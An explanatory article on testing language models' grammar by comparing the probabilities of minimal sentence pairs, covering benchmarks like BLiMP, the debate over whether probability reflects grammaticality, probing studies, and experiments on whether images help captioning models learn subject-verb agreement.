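# Measuring grammatical preferences by comparing the probabilities of minimal pairs, in text and in image captions

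## What is a minimal pair, and how are the probabilities of two sentences compared?

In research on language models, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh". Researchers use minimal pairs to test whether a language model has learned a rule of grammar from its training text. They compute the probability that the model gives to each sentence and count the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. The model's accuracy is the share of correct pairs in a test set, and random choice would give 50%. The same comparison works for models that write image captions, where the probability of a sentence also depends on the picture.

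How small the difference between the two sentences must be depends partly on the definition of a minimal pair. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, require the bad sentence to contain exactly one error and to be a likely mistake by someone trying to express the good sentence's meaning. Their toy example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight resulting strings are grammatical, which gives fifteen pairs of a good and a bad string, but only seven of these are minimal pairs. "The moon emerges" and "A moons emerges" are not a minimal pair, because both the article and the noun change.

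Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical is simpler than comparing probabilities, but it tests more than grammar. As Hu and colleagues point out, the model must also have learned what "grammatical" means and how to answer questions. A model whose training text never contained the word could know sentence structure fully and still fail. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, gave 19 models pairs of Ukrainian sentences labelled A and B, asked which one followed the standard language, then swapped the two sentences and asked again. Ten of the models chose the same letter both times on more than 95% of the pairs, so their answers depended almost entirely on position. Comparing probabilities needs no question, but it requires access to the probabilities, which a chat interface alone does not give.

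### Grammatical, acceptable, probable

A sentence is grammatical if it follows the rules of a language. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, but they can measure acceptability, which is how well-formed a sentence seems to speakers, as shown by their ratings. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, treat grammaticality as one of several influences on those ratings, along with plausibility and the effort of processing the sentence. Ratings do not always match grammaticality. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, discuss "More people have been to Russia than I have", which speakers tend to accept although its comparison is ill-formed, and "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which speakers reject although it breaks no rule (it has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish").

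A sentence's probability under a model is the chance that a sentence drawn at random from the model would be exactly that one. Much of what determines this probability has nothing to do with grammar. Lau and colleagues give the example of "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", which are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable because "yak" is a much rarer word. Longer sentences also tend to be less probable than shorter ones.

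Lau and colleagues show that a small probability cut-off ε cannot separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so at most 1/ε sentences can have a probability above ε. A cut-off of 0.01 would therefore allow at most a hundred grammatical sentences, but a language has no such limit. A minimal pair needs no cut-off, because we only compare the probabilities of two nearly identical sentences.

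### From tokens to the probability of a sentence

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, though in practice the unit is usually the token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *N-gram Language Models*). A token may be a whole word or a piece of one. Models have a finite vocabulary, but they can handle open-ended text because the vocabulary includes pieces of words that combine into longer words (lecture notes for *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course at Columbia University). A common word like "table" may be a single token, while a rarer one takes two or three.

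The step from next-token probabilities to the probability of a sentence is the chain rule of probability theory. For a sentence of n tokens,

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁ t₂) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where P(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Jurafsky and Martin work through a case with a very simple model, which looks back only one word and takes its probabilities from counts of queries to a restaurant-information system. "I want English food" gets 0.25 (for "I" at the start) × 0.33 ("want" after "I") × 0.0011 ("English" after "want") × 0.5 ("food" after "English") × 0.68 (the query ends after "food"), or about 0.000031. Large language models condition on much more of the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same.

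A product like this shrinks quickly as the sentence gets longer, and eventually becomes too small for a computer to represent. Programs therefore use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. It is normally negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the sentence. Taking logarithms never changes which of two sentences is more probable.

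The margin of a minimal pair is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. A pair counts as correct if its margin is positive, and the size of a positive margin doesn't affect accuracy.

### A worked pair

"The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is an example from *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016). The verb has to agree with "keys", but the noun just before it is the singular "cabinet". A noun that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an attractor. An attractor makes the pair a harder test, because a model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would give "is" the higher probability.

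The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and every word counts as one token. Logarithms are natural ones.

| Token | Probability in the sentence with "are" | Probability in the sentence with "is" | Difference in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| keys | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| to | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| cabinet | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
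| are / is | 0.06 | 0.04 | +0.41 |
| on | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.22 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| table | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Whole sentence | 2.16 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.28 × 10⁻¹³ | +0.52 |

The first five rows contribute nothing, and they would contribute nothing whatever numbers stood in them. Each of those tokens is the same in both sentences and follows the same words, so a model that works from left to right must give it the same probability twice. To put this generally, let c be the shared opening, v⁺ and v⁻ the right and the wrong verb form, and r₁ … rₖ the tokens after the verb. The chain rule gives

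log P(grammatical) = log P(c) + log P(v⁺ | c) + Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | c, v⁺, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)

and the same expression with v⁻ for the ungrammatical sentence. On subtraction log P(c) drops out exactly:

margin = log [P(v⁺ | c) / P(v⁻ | c)] + Σⱼ log [P(rⱼ | c, v⁺, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁) / P(rⱼ | c, v⁻, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁)]

The margin is the log-ratio of the two verb forms' probabilities, plus any difference the verb makes to the log-probabilities of the words after it. In this example, the verb contributes 0.41, "on" adds 0.22 because it is slightly more likely after "are", and "table" subtracts 0.11. The resulting margin of 0.52 means that the grammatical sentence is about 1.7 times as probable as the other. Both sentences have a probability of roughly one or two in ten trillion, but the margin depends only on their ratio.

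The opening's own probability cancels in the subtraction, but the opening still affects the comparison because the probabilities of "are" and "is" are conditional on it. If the model has learned agreement, the effect should appear in these conditional probabilities. The subtraction doesn't remove other differences between the two verb forms, such as how common each is in general.

### One word or the whole sentence

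Linzen and colleagues compared only the two verb forms, which keeps the first term of the margin and drops the sum. The reason to do this is that later words can reverse the result. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *BLiMP*, the paper behind the best-known English benchmark of minimal pairs, with "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model makes an agreement error by giving "is" 1.5 times the probability of "are" after "The cats". If "numerous" is ten times as probable after "are" as after "is", the margin of the whole sentence is still about +1.9, and the pair counts as correct.

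Single-word scoring, however, works only when the error lies in one word and everything needed to recognise it comes earlier in the sentence, as Marvin and Linzen (2018) explain in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. Their counterexample is the pair "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here". The second sentence is ungrammatical because "ever" normally needs a negation such as "no" before it. The sentences differ only in their first word, and both "No" and "Most" are acceptable there. The error appears only at "ever", which is in both sentences, so comparing two candidate words after a shared opening cannot reveal it. Marvin and Linzen therefore scored complete sentences.

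That solution has a drawback when the sentences differ in their first word. They have no shared opening to cancel, so the margin also reflects how common "No students" and "Most students" are in general. The neural model that Marvin and Linzen tested chose the grammatical sentence in only 40% of the simple pairs of this type. Its word-by-word log-probabilities suggested that it was sensitive to the difference at "ever", but the ungrammatical sentence already had too large a lead. A low score on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned the rule.

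When the two sentences open differently, it is still possible to score a single word with what Warstadt and colleagues call the two-prefix method, which compares the probability of a shared word after each opening. For example, it compares the probability of "ever" after "No students have" with its probability after "Most students have". Warstadt and colleagues compared single-word and whole-sentence scoring on the parts of their benchmark that allowed both. The averages were broadly similar, but individual results sometimes differed a good deal. The language model Transformer-XL did much worse on subject-verb agreement with whole-sentence scoring, apparently because its probabilities for the words after the verb, which are irrelevant to agreement, often outweighed the difference at the verb.

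Tokens complicate the single-word method further. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) mark the beginning of a word with a space at the front of its first token. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) explains that nothing marks the end of the word until the next token. If a vocabulary splits "smiles" into "smile" and "s", the probability of the token "smile" covers both verb forms. Since "smile" followed by "s" can never be more probable than "smile" alone, a naive comparison would favour the plural verb every time. Multiplying each verb's probability by the probability that a new word begins next corrects this. *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) gives the correct formulas and warns of faulty methods. Whole-sentence scoring avoids the problem because the sum already includes the token after the verb.

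### From Wikipedia sentences to BLiMP and beyond

The approach began with Linzen and colleagues in 2016. They collected about 1.35 million sentences with present-tense verbs from Wikipedia and tested LSTMs, the neural networks then standard for language, which process a text one word at a time. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word chose the wrong verb form in 6.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% for a network trained directly to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. On the sentences with the most attractors, the next-word model did worse than chance. A far larger model from Google chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement, but later work contradicted this. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, describes LSTMs trained only to predict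 the next word that reached high agreement accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

The Wikipedia experiment also showed a weakness of natural text as test material. A network given only the common nouns before each verb, in order, still got the verb's number right about 96% of the time. Most ordinary sentences are so simple that a model can get them right with a shortcut, without having learned the rule. Marvin and Linzen therefore generated their sentences from templates, such as "the" + singular noun + verb, and filled each slot with every word on a list. This produced about 350,000 pairs, including all four combinations of singular and plural for sentences with two nouns. Their LSTM scored 94% on pairs like "The author laughs/laugh" and 57% on pairs like "The farmer near the parents smiles/smile". Human participants scored 96% and 85% respectively.

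BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, extended the templates to a much wider range of English grammar. Warstadt and colleagues posted it in December 2019, though it is usually cited as 2020. It has 67 types of contrast with 1,000 generated pairs each, in twelve groups that cover phenomena such as agreement, the placement of "ever" and the formation of questions. A script draws words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, annotated so that verbs get suitable subjects and objects. The two sentences of a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one item (sometimes only in its position). To check the labels, twenty people judged five pairs of every type. Their majority vote matched the intended answer in 96.4% of cases, and their individual judgements matched it in 88.6%. Warstadt and colleagues dropped two further types of contrast that failed the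 check.

Generated sentences can be odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", which Warstadt and colleagues cite from their own data. They argue that both sentences in such a pair are equally implausible, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes both the implausible meanings and the low structural variety of the sentences. In the original tests, GPT-2 scored 81.5% and a model based on counts of five-word sequences scored 61.2%. Not all later tests use the same scoring rule. For example, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) compares log-probability per token instead of the plain sum.

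Those scores are now out of date. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) automatically built 128,321 agreement pairs in 101 languages from grammatically annotated text. The models in their main comparison scored between 96% and 99.5% on the English pairs. Jumelet and colleagues scored whole sentences, partly because the verb comes before its subject in many of the languages, and reported the average margin alongside accuracy as a measure of the model's certainty. Researchers are also still building sets for single languages, such as *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which covers 50 phenomena of Romanian. The Ukrainian set by Babarytskyi and colleagues includes subject-verb agreement only as a control, to check that the scoring works, and the 19 models average 95% on it.

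## Why would a probability say anything about grammar?

A sentence can be grammatical without being probable. Noam Chomsky showed this in *Syntactic Structures* (1957) with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which nobody was likely to have said before. English speakers still recognize that it is grammatical and that "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not. Chomsky expected that if we ranked all word sequences of a given length by their statistical resemblance to English, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be mixed throughout the list.

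The linguist Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, gives an example of each combination:

| Sentence | Follows the rules? | Likely to occur? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | yes | no |
| The a dog saw | no | no |

"The lettuce that the cabbage saw ran away" is odd but breaks no grammatical rule. A sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets are" breaks the agreement rule, but people often make this mistake when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes just before the verb. If a sentence's probability can so easily fail to match its grammaticality, the claim that comparing probabilities tests grammar at all needs an argument.

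### The case against

Katzir holds that the distinction between correct and probable is fundamental to people but missing from language models, because "LLMs only output probabilities". Linguists distinguish competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge in real time with limited memory and attention. Someone who says "The key to the cabinets were missing" usually knows the rule and can correct the sentence on a second look. Katzir also argues that a language model's errors are errors of competence, so if it prefers "were", that is what it has learned.

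A second criticism came out of a dispute about testing methods. Dentella, Günther and Leivada had asked three OpenAI models and 80 people whether individual sentences were grammatical, and the models did little better than chance. A team led by Jennifer Hu then turned the sentences into minimal pairs, compared their probabilities and found accuracy close to 100%. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this method applies different standards to people and models. A person can judge whether a single sentence is well formed, so they argue that a model that needs a second sentence for comparison already differs from humans.

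Leivada and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. If probability reflects grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The counting argument by Lau and colleagues already rules out such a threshold for a whole language, but one might still exist for the few thousand short sentences of a test set. In the data from Hu's team, the best possible threshold sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for one OpenAI model and 58% for another. For 13 open models, tested on the same sentences and on BLiMP, the best thresholds sorted between 55% and 61% correctly. Leivada and colleagues also suggested a simpler reason for the high scores on pairs, namely that well-formed sentences are more common in the training text.

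### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues accept that probability and grammaticality are different. Their defence of minimal pairs begins with a simple model of how text comes about. A writer has a message m in mind and either puts it into words according to the rules or makes an error on the way. The probability of a string s is then a sum over every message that could have led to it, by either route:

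P(s) = Σₘ P(m) × [P(correct | m) × P(s | m, correct) + P(error | m) × P(s | m, error)]

A message here is a meaning plus a choice of wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" describe the same event but count as two messages. With this convention, every message has exactly one correct string, and every grammatical string correctly expresses exactly one message. An ungrammatical string doesn't correctly express any message, so it can only arise through an error.

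Let ε now be the small probability of an error (it was a cut-off in the previous section), and let K be the number of different errors a writer could make at each step. A particular single error then has probability of about ε/K, a particular combination of two errors about (ε/K)², and so on. The rest of the derivation takes three steps.

1. Take a grammatical sentence s with the message m\*. Nearly all its probability comes from writers who meant m\* and made no error, so P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(m\*). Since ε is small, log P(s) ≈ log P(m\*).

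2. Now take its ungrammatical partner s′. Only errors lead to s′, and single errors are by far the most likely. So P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) × P(M₁), where P(M₁) is the total probability of all messages whose correct sentence is one error away from s′. The message m\* is one of them. Writing A for P(M₁) / (K × P(m\*)), we get log P(s′) ≈ log P(m\*) + log ε + log A.

3. Subtracting the second result from the first removes log P(m\*):

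margin ≈ −log ε − log A

If A is roughly the same for all pairs, the margin depends only on how rare the error is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers make an error 1% of the time, that 20 different errors are possible, and that m\* is the only message one error away from s′. Then A is 0.05, the grammatical sentence is 2,000 times as probable as its partner, and the margin is about 7.6 in natural logarithms. If the message were a billion times rarer, both probabilities would fall by the same factor and the margin would stay at 7.6. The method can therefore handle Chomsky's example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which may be less probable than many ungrammatical sentences but is compared only with "Colorless green ideas sleeps furiously".

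Under some theories of grammar, a model should give every ungrammatical string a probability of zero. Hu and colleagues reply that this would be undesirable in a language model, which has to deal with the errors people make.

### When the message does not cancel

The most important assumption for test design is that A is constant. It fails when s′ is also one error away from some other sentence with a much more probable message. In Hu and colleagues' toy set of eight strings about moons, GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People have far more reason to write about one moon than about several, and "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moon emerges".

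With the invented numbers from above, the formula makes "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge" once the message about one moon is about 2,000 times as probable as the message about several. The same ungrammatical string would still be far less probable than "The moon emerges". The pair is therefore badly matched, and GPT-2's preference doesn't show that it has failed to learn agreement. Oddly, Hu and colleagues count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the seven minimal pairs of their toy set, because the strings are one edit apart. But their own definition requires the bad string to be a likely attempt at the good string's message, and "The moon emerge" is more likely an attempt at "The moon emerges".

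Agreement tests usually keep the noun and change only the verb, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. "The moons emerges" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". If all single errors are equally likely, as the derivation assumes, the probable message about one moon raises the probability of "The moons emerges" just as much. Changing the verb helps to the extent that writers get the verb wrong more often than the noun.

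In the other example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not. But the second is probably a slip for "She went to the store herself" or "He went to the store himself", and both of these are much more probable than a sentence about someone called Cordelia. A model that gives the second sentence the higher probability may still have learned that "he" and "herself" don't go together. Comparing the second sentence with "He went to the store himself" would be a fairer test.

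In both examples, the plausibility of the message is a confound. Word frequency is a confound in the same way. A message includes the choice of wording, so a rare name or an unusual synonym makes the message less probable.

The derivation rests on several other assumptions:

- **Errors are rare, and about equally rare for all messages.** Some constructions invite mistakes. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with three clauses nested inside one another, and attractors are another obvious case. A smaller margin on such sentences may only mean that the training text contains more of these errors. If nearly everyone who slips makes the same slip, and more than half of writers slip, the ungrammatical sentence becomes the more probable one. A model that had learned the text accurately would then fail the pair.
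- **The grammatical sentence is not mainly a slip for something else.** "The untied states signed the treaty" is grammatical, but most of its probability presumably comes from people who meant "United States".
- **Messages several errors away contribute almost nothing.** This could fail if an extremely common phrase lay two or three errors away, but in a well-made pair the intended sentence is only one error away and should dominate.
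- **The language model has learned the probabilities of real text reasonably well.** The derivation is about text, and it carries over to a model only on this condition. Hu and colleagues consider it reasonable for mid-sized models trained on internet text. It is less safe for models with further training to follow instructions, which changes the probabilities of the next token.

### Three predictions and 280,000 pairs

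Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. They scored the English sentences with two models, GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B, and the Chinese ones with two related models.

The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message. They were strongly correlated in all the datasets. The correlation generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, which Hu and colleagues measured with a separate model that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. The strong correlation rules out the idea that all ungrammatical strings have the same near-zero probability, but otherwise it is weak support. The sentences in a pair share most of their words, so even a model based only on word frequencies would produce a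 high correlation.

The second prediction is more informative. If the message cancels, the margin should be larger where people see a larger difference in acceptability. To test this, Hu and colleagues used existing ratings on a seven-point scale for 1,883 English pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and 213 Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook. The comparison with people therefore uses less than 1% of the 280,000 pairs. In some of the rated pairs, the two sentences had little in common. One pair combined a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". A filter removed about a quarter of the pairs, those whose sentences differed most in spelling.

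On the remaining pairs, larger margins went with larger differences in ratings in both languages. The theory also implies that this correlation should weaken as the two meanings become less similar, since the message then no longer cancels. This happened in English, but the Chinese data showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied too little in how well they matched, that Chinese ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the model used to compare meanings was worse for Chinese. It is hard to choose between these explanations with so few Chinese pairs, and human ratings support the part of the theory about matching only in English.

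The third prediction concerns the threshold. For each of five English datasets, Hu and colleagues ignored the pairing and measured how well a score separated all the grammatical sentences from all the ungrammatical ones. Their measure, the AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. It is 0.5 if the score is useless and 1 if the separation is perfect. They tried the plain log-probability and four versions corrected for length or word frequency, and no AUC exceeded 0.75. The same models were about 80% accurate on standard minimal pairs.

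Both figures are shares of comparisons won. The difference is that accuracy sets each grammatical sentence against its own partner, while the AUC sets it against every ungrammatical sentence in the pool. In the theory, a grammatical sentence g with message m₁ beats an ungrammatical sentence u, a slip for message m₂, when

log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > log ε − log K

The right-hand side is a fixed negative number, so the grammatical sentence starts with an advantage. If the two sentences have unrelated messages, the left-hand side can easily be negative enough to outweigh that advantage.

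To get a rough idea of the size of this effect, suppose a model gets every pair right, always by the margin of 7.6 from the invented example earlier. Suppose also that the log-probabilities of the messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which differences in sentence length and a few rare words could easily produce. A random grammatical sentence is then more probable than a random ungrammatical one only about 70% of the time. Even though the model gets every pair right, the best possible threshold sorts only about 65% of the sentences correctly, which is not far above the 55% to 61% that Leivada and colleagues found.

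The theory implies only that separation may be poor, and the critics also expected a low AUC, so finding one is a weak test of the theory. The derivation does show that overlapping probabilities are not enough to infer that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

### Judging one sentence at a time

The threshold objection therefore doesn't show that models haven't learned grammar. The complaint about double standards is harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues respond that a fair test has to suit its subject, and that nobody should measure a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, similarly warn against overlooking a task's side demands, which can make a model fail even when it has the ability being tested. This is a good answer if the claim is that a model has learned, say, subject-verb agreement. But Leivada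 and colleagues are right that a score on pairs doesn't establish that a model judges sentences as people do.

The model scores each sentence separately and the researcher compares the scores afterwards, so it is also slightly misleading to say that the model needs a comparison. In the test with human ratings, both people and models scored single sentences, and the researchers subtracted the scores later. The difference is that a person can judge grammar alone, while the model's score also depends on how likely the message is.

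The theory is partly compatible with the suggestion that models simply assign higher probability to well-formed sentences because these resemble the text they were trained on. Writers mostly follow the rules, so grammatical sentences are more common than their ungrammatical partners, and this is why probabilities carry information about grammar. But the derivation would hold equally for a table of how often each sentence occurs, so it explains why a positive margin is evidence of grammar in the text, not what the model has learned from that text. To rule out memory, the test sentences must be ones the model is unlikely to have seen, such as the strange generated sentences of BLiMP. Even then, a model might succeed by using some rule other than the grammatical one.

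The remaining objection is Katzir's, that a model provides only probabilities. Hu and colleagues don't refute it, since in their theory a low probability can mean an unlikely message, an error or both, and the probability alone doesn't show which. But a model does many internal computations before it produces a probability, and two studies from 2026 looked for grammaticality in those computations.

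In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state at the end of a sentence, to distinguish 50,000 ordinary English sentences from copies with random words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then applied the probe to established tests of grammar that it had not been trained on. In six base models, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences, judged one at a time, better than log-probability per token did. It did worse than log-probability on pairs that differ only in plausibility, which is desirable in a measure of grammar.

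The English probe also worked to some extent in other languages. On a set of unpaired Russian sentences, log-probability had an AUC between 0.44 and 0.47 in the four models tested, which is worse than chance. This is consistent with the theory if the ungrammatical sentences tend to express more probable messages. The probe had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.65 on the same sentences. But on Dutch minimal pairs, log-probability beat the probe in all four models, with an accuracy of 86% against 84% in the best model. Reading the internal state therefore has the clearest advantage when the sentences are unpaired.

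Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the models' internal states for grammatical sentences and for ungrammatical ones, then classified new sentences by their position along the line between the two averages. As a control, they applied the probe just before the error in each ungrammatical sentence. It performed within three percentage points of a probe trained on shuffled labels, as expected if it responds to the error itself. Li and Kim conclude that the models have a representation of grammaticality that extends across many kinds of error and that plausibility and similar properties don't fully explain.

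These results count against the strong form of Katzir's claim, that language models have no distinction between correct and probable. They don't show that the models use the distinction when they predict the next word, because a probe can find information that the rest of the model doesn't use. They also don't show that models have a difference between competence and performance, since neither study tested whether a model can detect and correct its own agreement errors, as a speaker can.

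## How is the comparison run on image captions?

A model can get many agreement pairs right without having learned the grammatical rule. English follows the hierarchical rule, under which a verb agrees with its grammatical subject. The model may instead have learned a linear rule, under which the verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. "A girl with a hat walks" is ambiguous between the rules because "girl" and "hat" are both singular. "Girls with a hat walk" fits only the hierarchical rule, since the linear rule would require "walks".

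Most ordinary sentences fit both rules, but children still learn the hierarchical one. In *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?*, Kuribayashi and Baldwin (2023) asked whether seeing makes this easier. They trained captioning models, with and without pictures, on captions of which at least 99% fitted both rules. They then used minimal pairs to test which rule each model preferred.

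A picture could plausibly help a model learn grammar. Given the caption "a cat with glasses walks", a picture shows that the cat is walking and the glasses are not. A model that can match the words to parts of the picture could use this to connect "walks" with "cat". Number is also easier to see in a picture, where one cat looks very different from three, than in text, where the difference may be a single letter. But some psychologists doubt that pictures alone help a learner much. A scene contains many things that could go with any given word, and children may need some grammar before they can work out which words go with which things.

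### Ambiguous and disambiguating captions

Kuribayashi and Baldwin used two kinds of data. The natural captions come from Conceptual Captions, a large collection of captioned images. The researchers kept only complete, grammatical sentences and removed those with expressions like "family" or "pair of", whose grammatical number is confusing. They then used a parser to sort the rest into ambiguous and disambiguating captions. "Young boys with school uniforms and backpacks prepare for school" is ambiguous because "boys" and "backpacks" are both plural, so the verb could agree with either. "Young girls dressed in colonial gear tie their shoes at farm" is disambiguating because the plural verb "tie" agrees with "girls" and not with the closer noun, the singular "gear". This gave 348,861 ambiguous image-caption pairs for training and 1,253 disambiguating ones for testing.

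A program generated the artificial captions from a template of a number, a colour and a shape, then "with", then another number, colour and shape, then one of ten actions. "Two yellow circles with three blue hexagons take a photo" is ambiguous, and "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" is disambiguating. The program also drew the pictures, which contain only the shapes in the caption and a symbol for the action on top of the subject's shape. There were 15,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs. The template allows 28,800 captions, 16,000 of them ambiguous, so the training set contained nearly every possible ambiguous caption.

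Real learners encounter some disambiguating sentences, so Kuribayashi and Baldwin added a few to the training data, at injection rates of 0, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%. The highest rate adds about 3,500 natural captions or 150 artificial ones, none of which appear in the test.

### The probability of a caption given its picture

For the picture with the red rectangles, the test pair is "two red rectangles with a black circle play soccer" and the same caption with "plays". The first caption follows the hierarchical rule and the second follows the linear rule. The calculation is the same as for plain text, except that the probability of every token also depends on the picture v. Both captions have the same picture, so their shared opening c, which ends at "circle", still cancels. If every word is one token, then

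margin = log [P(play | c, v) / P(plays | c, v)] + log [P(soccer | c, play, v) / P(soccer | c, plays, v)]

A positive margin means the model is counted as choosing the hierarchical rule. Kuribayashi and Baldwin summarized these choices as a macro-F1 score multiplied by 100, where chance is 50. On a balanced test set, a model that always followed the linear rule would score 0, and one that always chose the same verb form would score about 33.

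### The models and the control

In each model, an encoder turns the picture into numerical features, and a decoder writes the caption from left to right, using those features at every word. The decoder has the same design as the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) but starts with random weights, so it can learn grammar only from the captions and pictures.

The encoders had already been trained to recognize images, and their training continued during the experiment. Kuribayashi and Baldwin tested ten encoders from four families (ViT, BEiT, DeiT and Swin), with between 5 million and 632 million parameters. They also tested two baselines, one with an untrained encoder and one with a decoder that had the weights of the original GPT-2, which had already been trained on a great deal of text.

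Each of these models has a control that was trained and tested with white noise in place of every picture. The difference between a model and its control therefore combines what the model learned from the training pictures with the information it gets from the test picture. All scores are averages over two training runs with different random seeds.

### Results by training step

Early in training on natural captions, and on artificial captions with few disambiguating examples, the models scored below 50. Kuribayashi and Baldwin interpret this as an initial preference for the linear rule. At injection rates of 0.5% or more, the models gradually moved to the hierarchical rule. On natural captions, pictures made no substantial difference at any of the four rates.

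The table gives scores at an injection rate of 1% for the two baselines and five of the ten encoders. The number in brackets is the model's score minus that of its white-noise control.

| Model | Natural, step 1,000 | Natural, step 5,000 | Natural, step 10,000 | Artificial, step 100 | Artificial, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 52.8 (+0.4) | 72.0 (−2.4) | 81.9 (−0.9) | 90.6 (+57.4) | 99.7 (−0.3) |
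| ViT-huge | 52.6 (+2.0) | 73.9 (−2.1) | 82.6 (+0.1) | 42.6 (+9.2) | 100 (0) |
| DeiT-base | 54.9 (+4.2) | 72.5 (−1.8) | 81.2 (−1.4) | 67.4 (+32.9) | 99.9 (+0.1) |
| Swin-base | 53.0 (+0.9) | 73.0 (−2.6) | 81.8 (−1.1) | 80.5 (+33.2) | 100 (0) |
| BEiT-large | 45.6 (+1.6) | 65.3 (+4.3) | 73.3 (+3.8) | 38.3 (+5.1) | 57.7 (−38.4) |
| Untrained encoder | 49.3 (+1.8) | 72.6 (−3.2) | 81.0 (−1.6) | 50.7 (+5.1) | 100 (0) |
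| Decoder from GPT-2 | 95.6 (0.0) | 97.0 (+0.2) | 96.6 (−0.1) | 90.8 (−9.2) | 100 (0) |

On natural captions, pictures gave a small early advantage that didn't last. At step 1,000, after about one and a half passes through the training data, the models with pictures scored 0.4 to 4.2 points higher than those without, for all ten pretrained encoders. They scored lower for eight of the ten at step 5,000 and for seven at step 10,000, but neither later difference is statistically significant. In the end, the models learned the hierarchical rule fairly well, and about equally well with or without pictures.

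On artificial captions, the early advantage was much larger. At step 100, all ten pretrained encoders raised the score, by amounts ranging from 5 points for BEiT-large to 57.4 for ViT-base. By step 500, the ViT-base control had caught up and scored 100, so the pictures had given at most a 400-step head start on something the model could also learn from the captions alone. For some encoders, the effect had reversed by step 500. The models with pictures scored 25 points below their control with BEiT-base and 38 points below with BEiT-large.

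The models did use the pictures that came with natural captions, so ignoring them doesn't explain the failure there. Kuribayashi and Baldwin had the models write captions and measured the overlap with the original ones on a scale from 0 to 100. With natural pictures the models reached 30 to 40, compared with about 15 for the controls. But good captions don't guarantee good agreement. At step 500, BEiT-large reproduced held-out artificial captions perfectly but scored only 57.7 on the test pairs. The held-out captions were all ambiguous, so a model can get them right under either rule. Across the encoders, neither image recognition nor caption quality clearly predicted how much the pictures helped with agreement.

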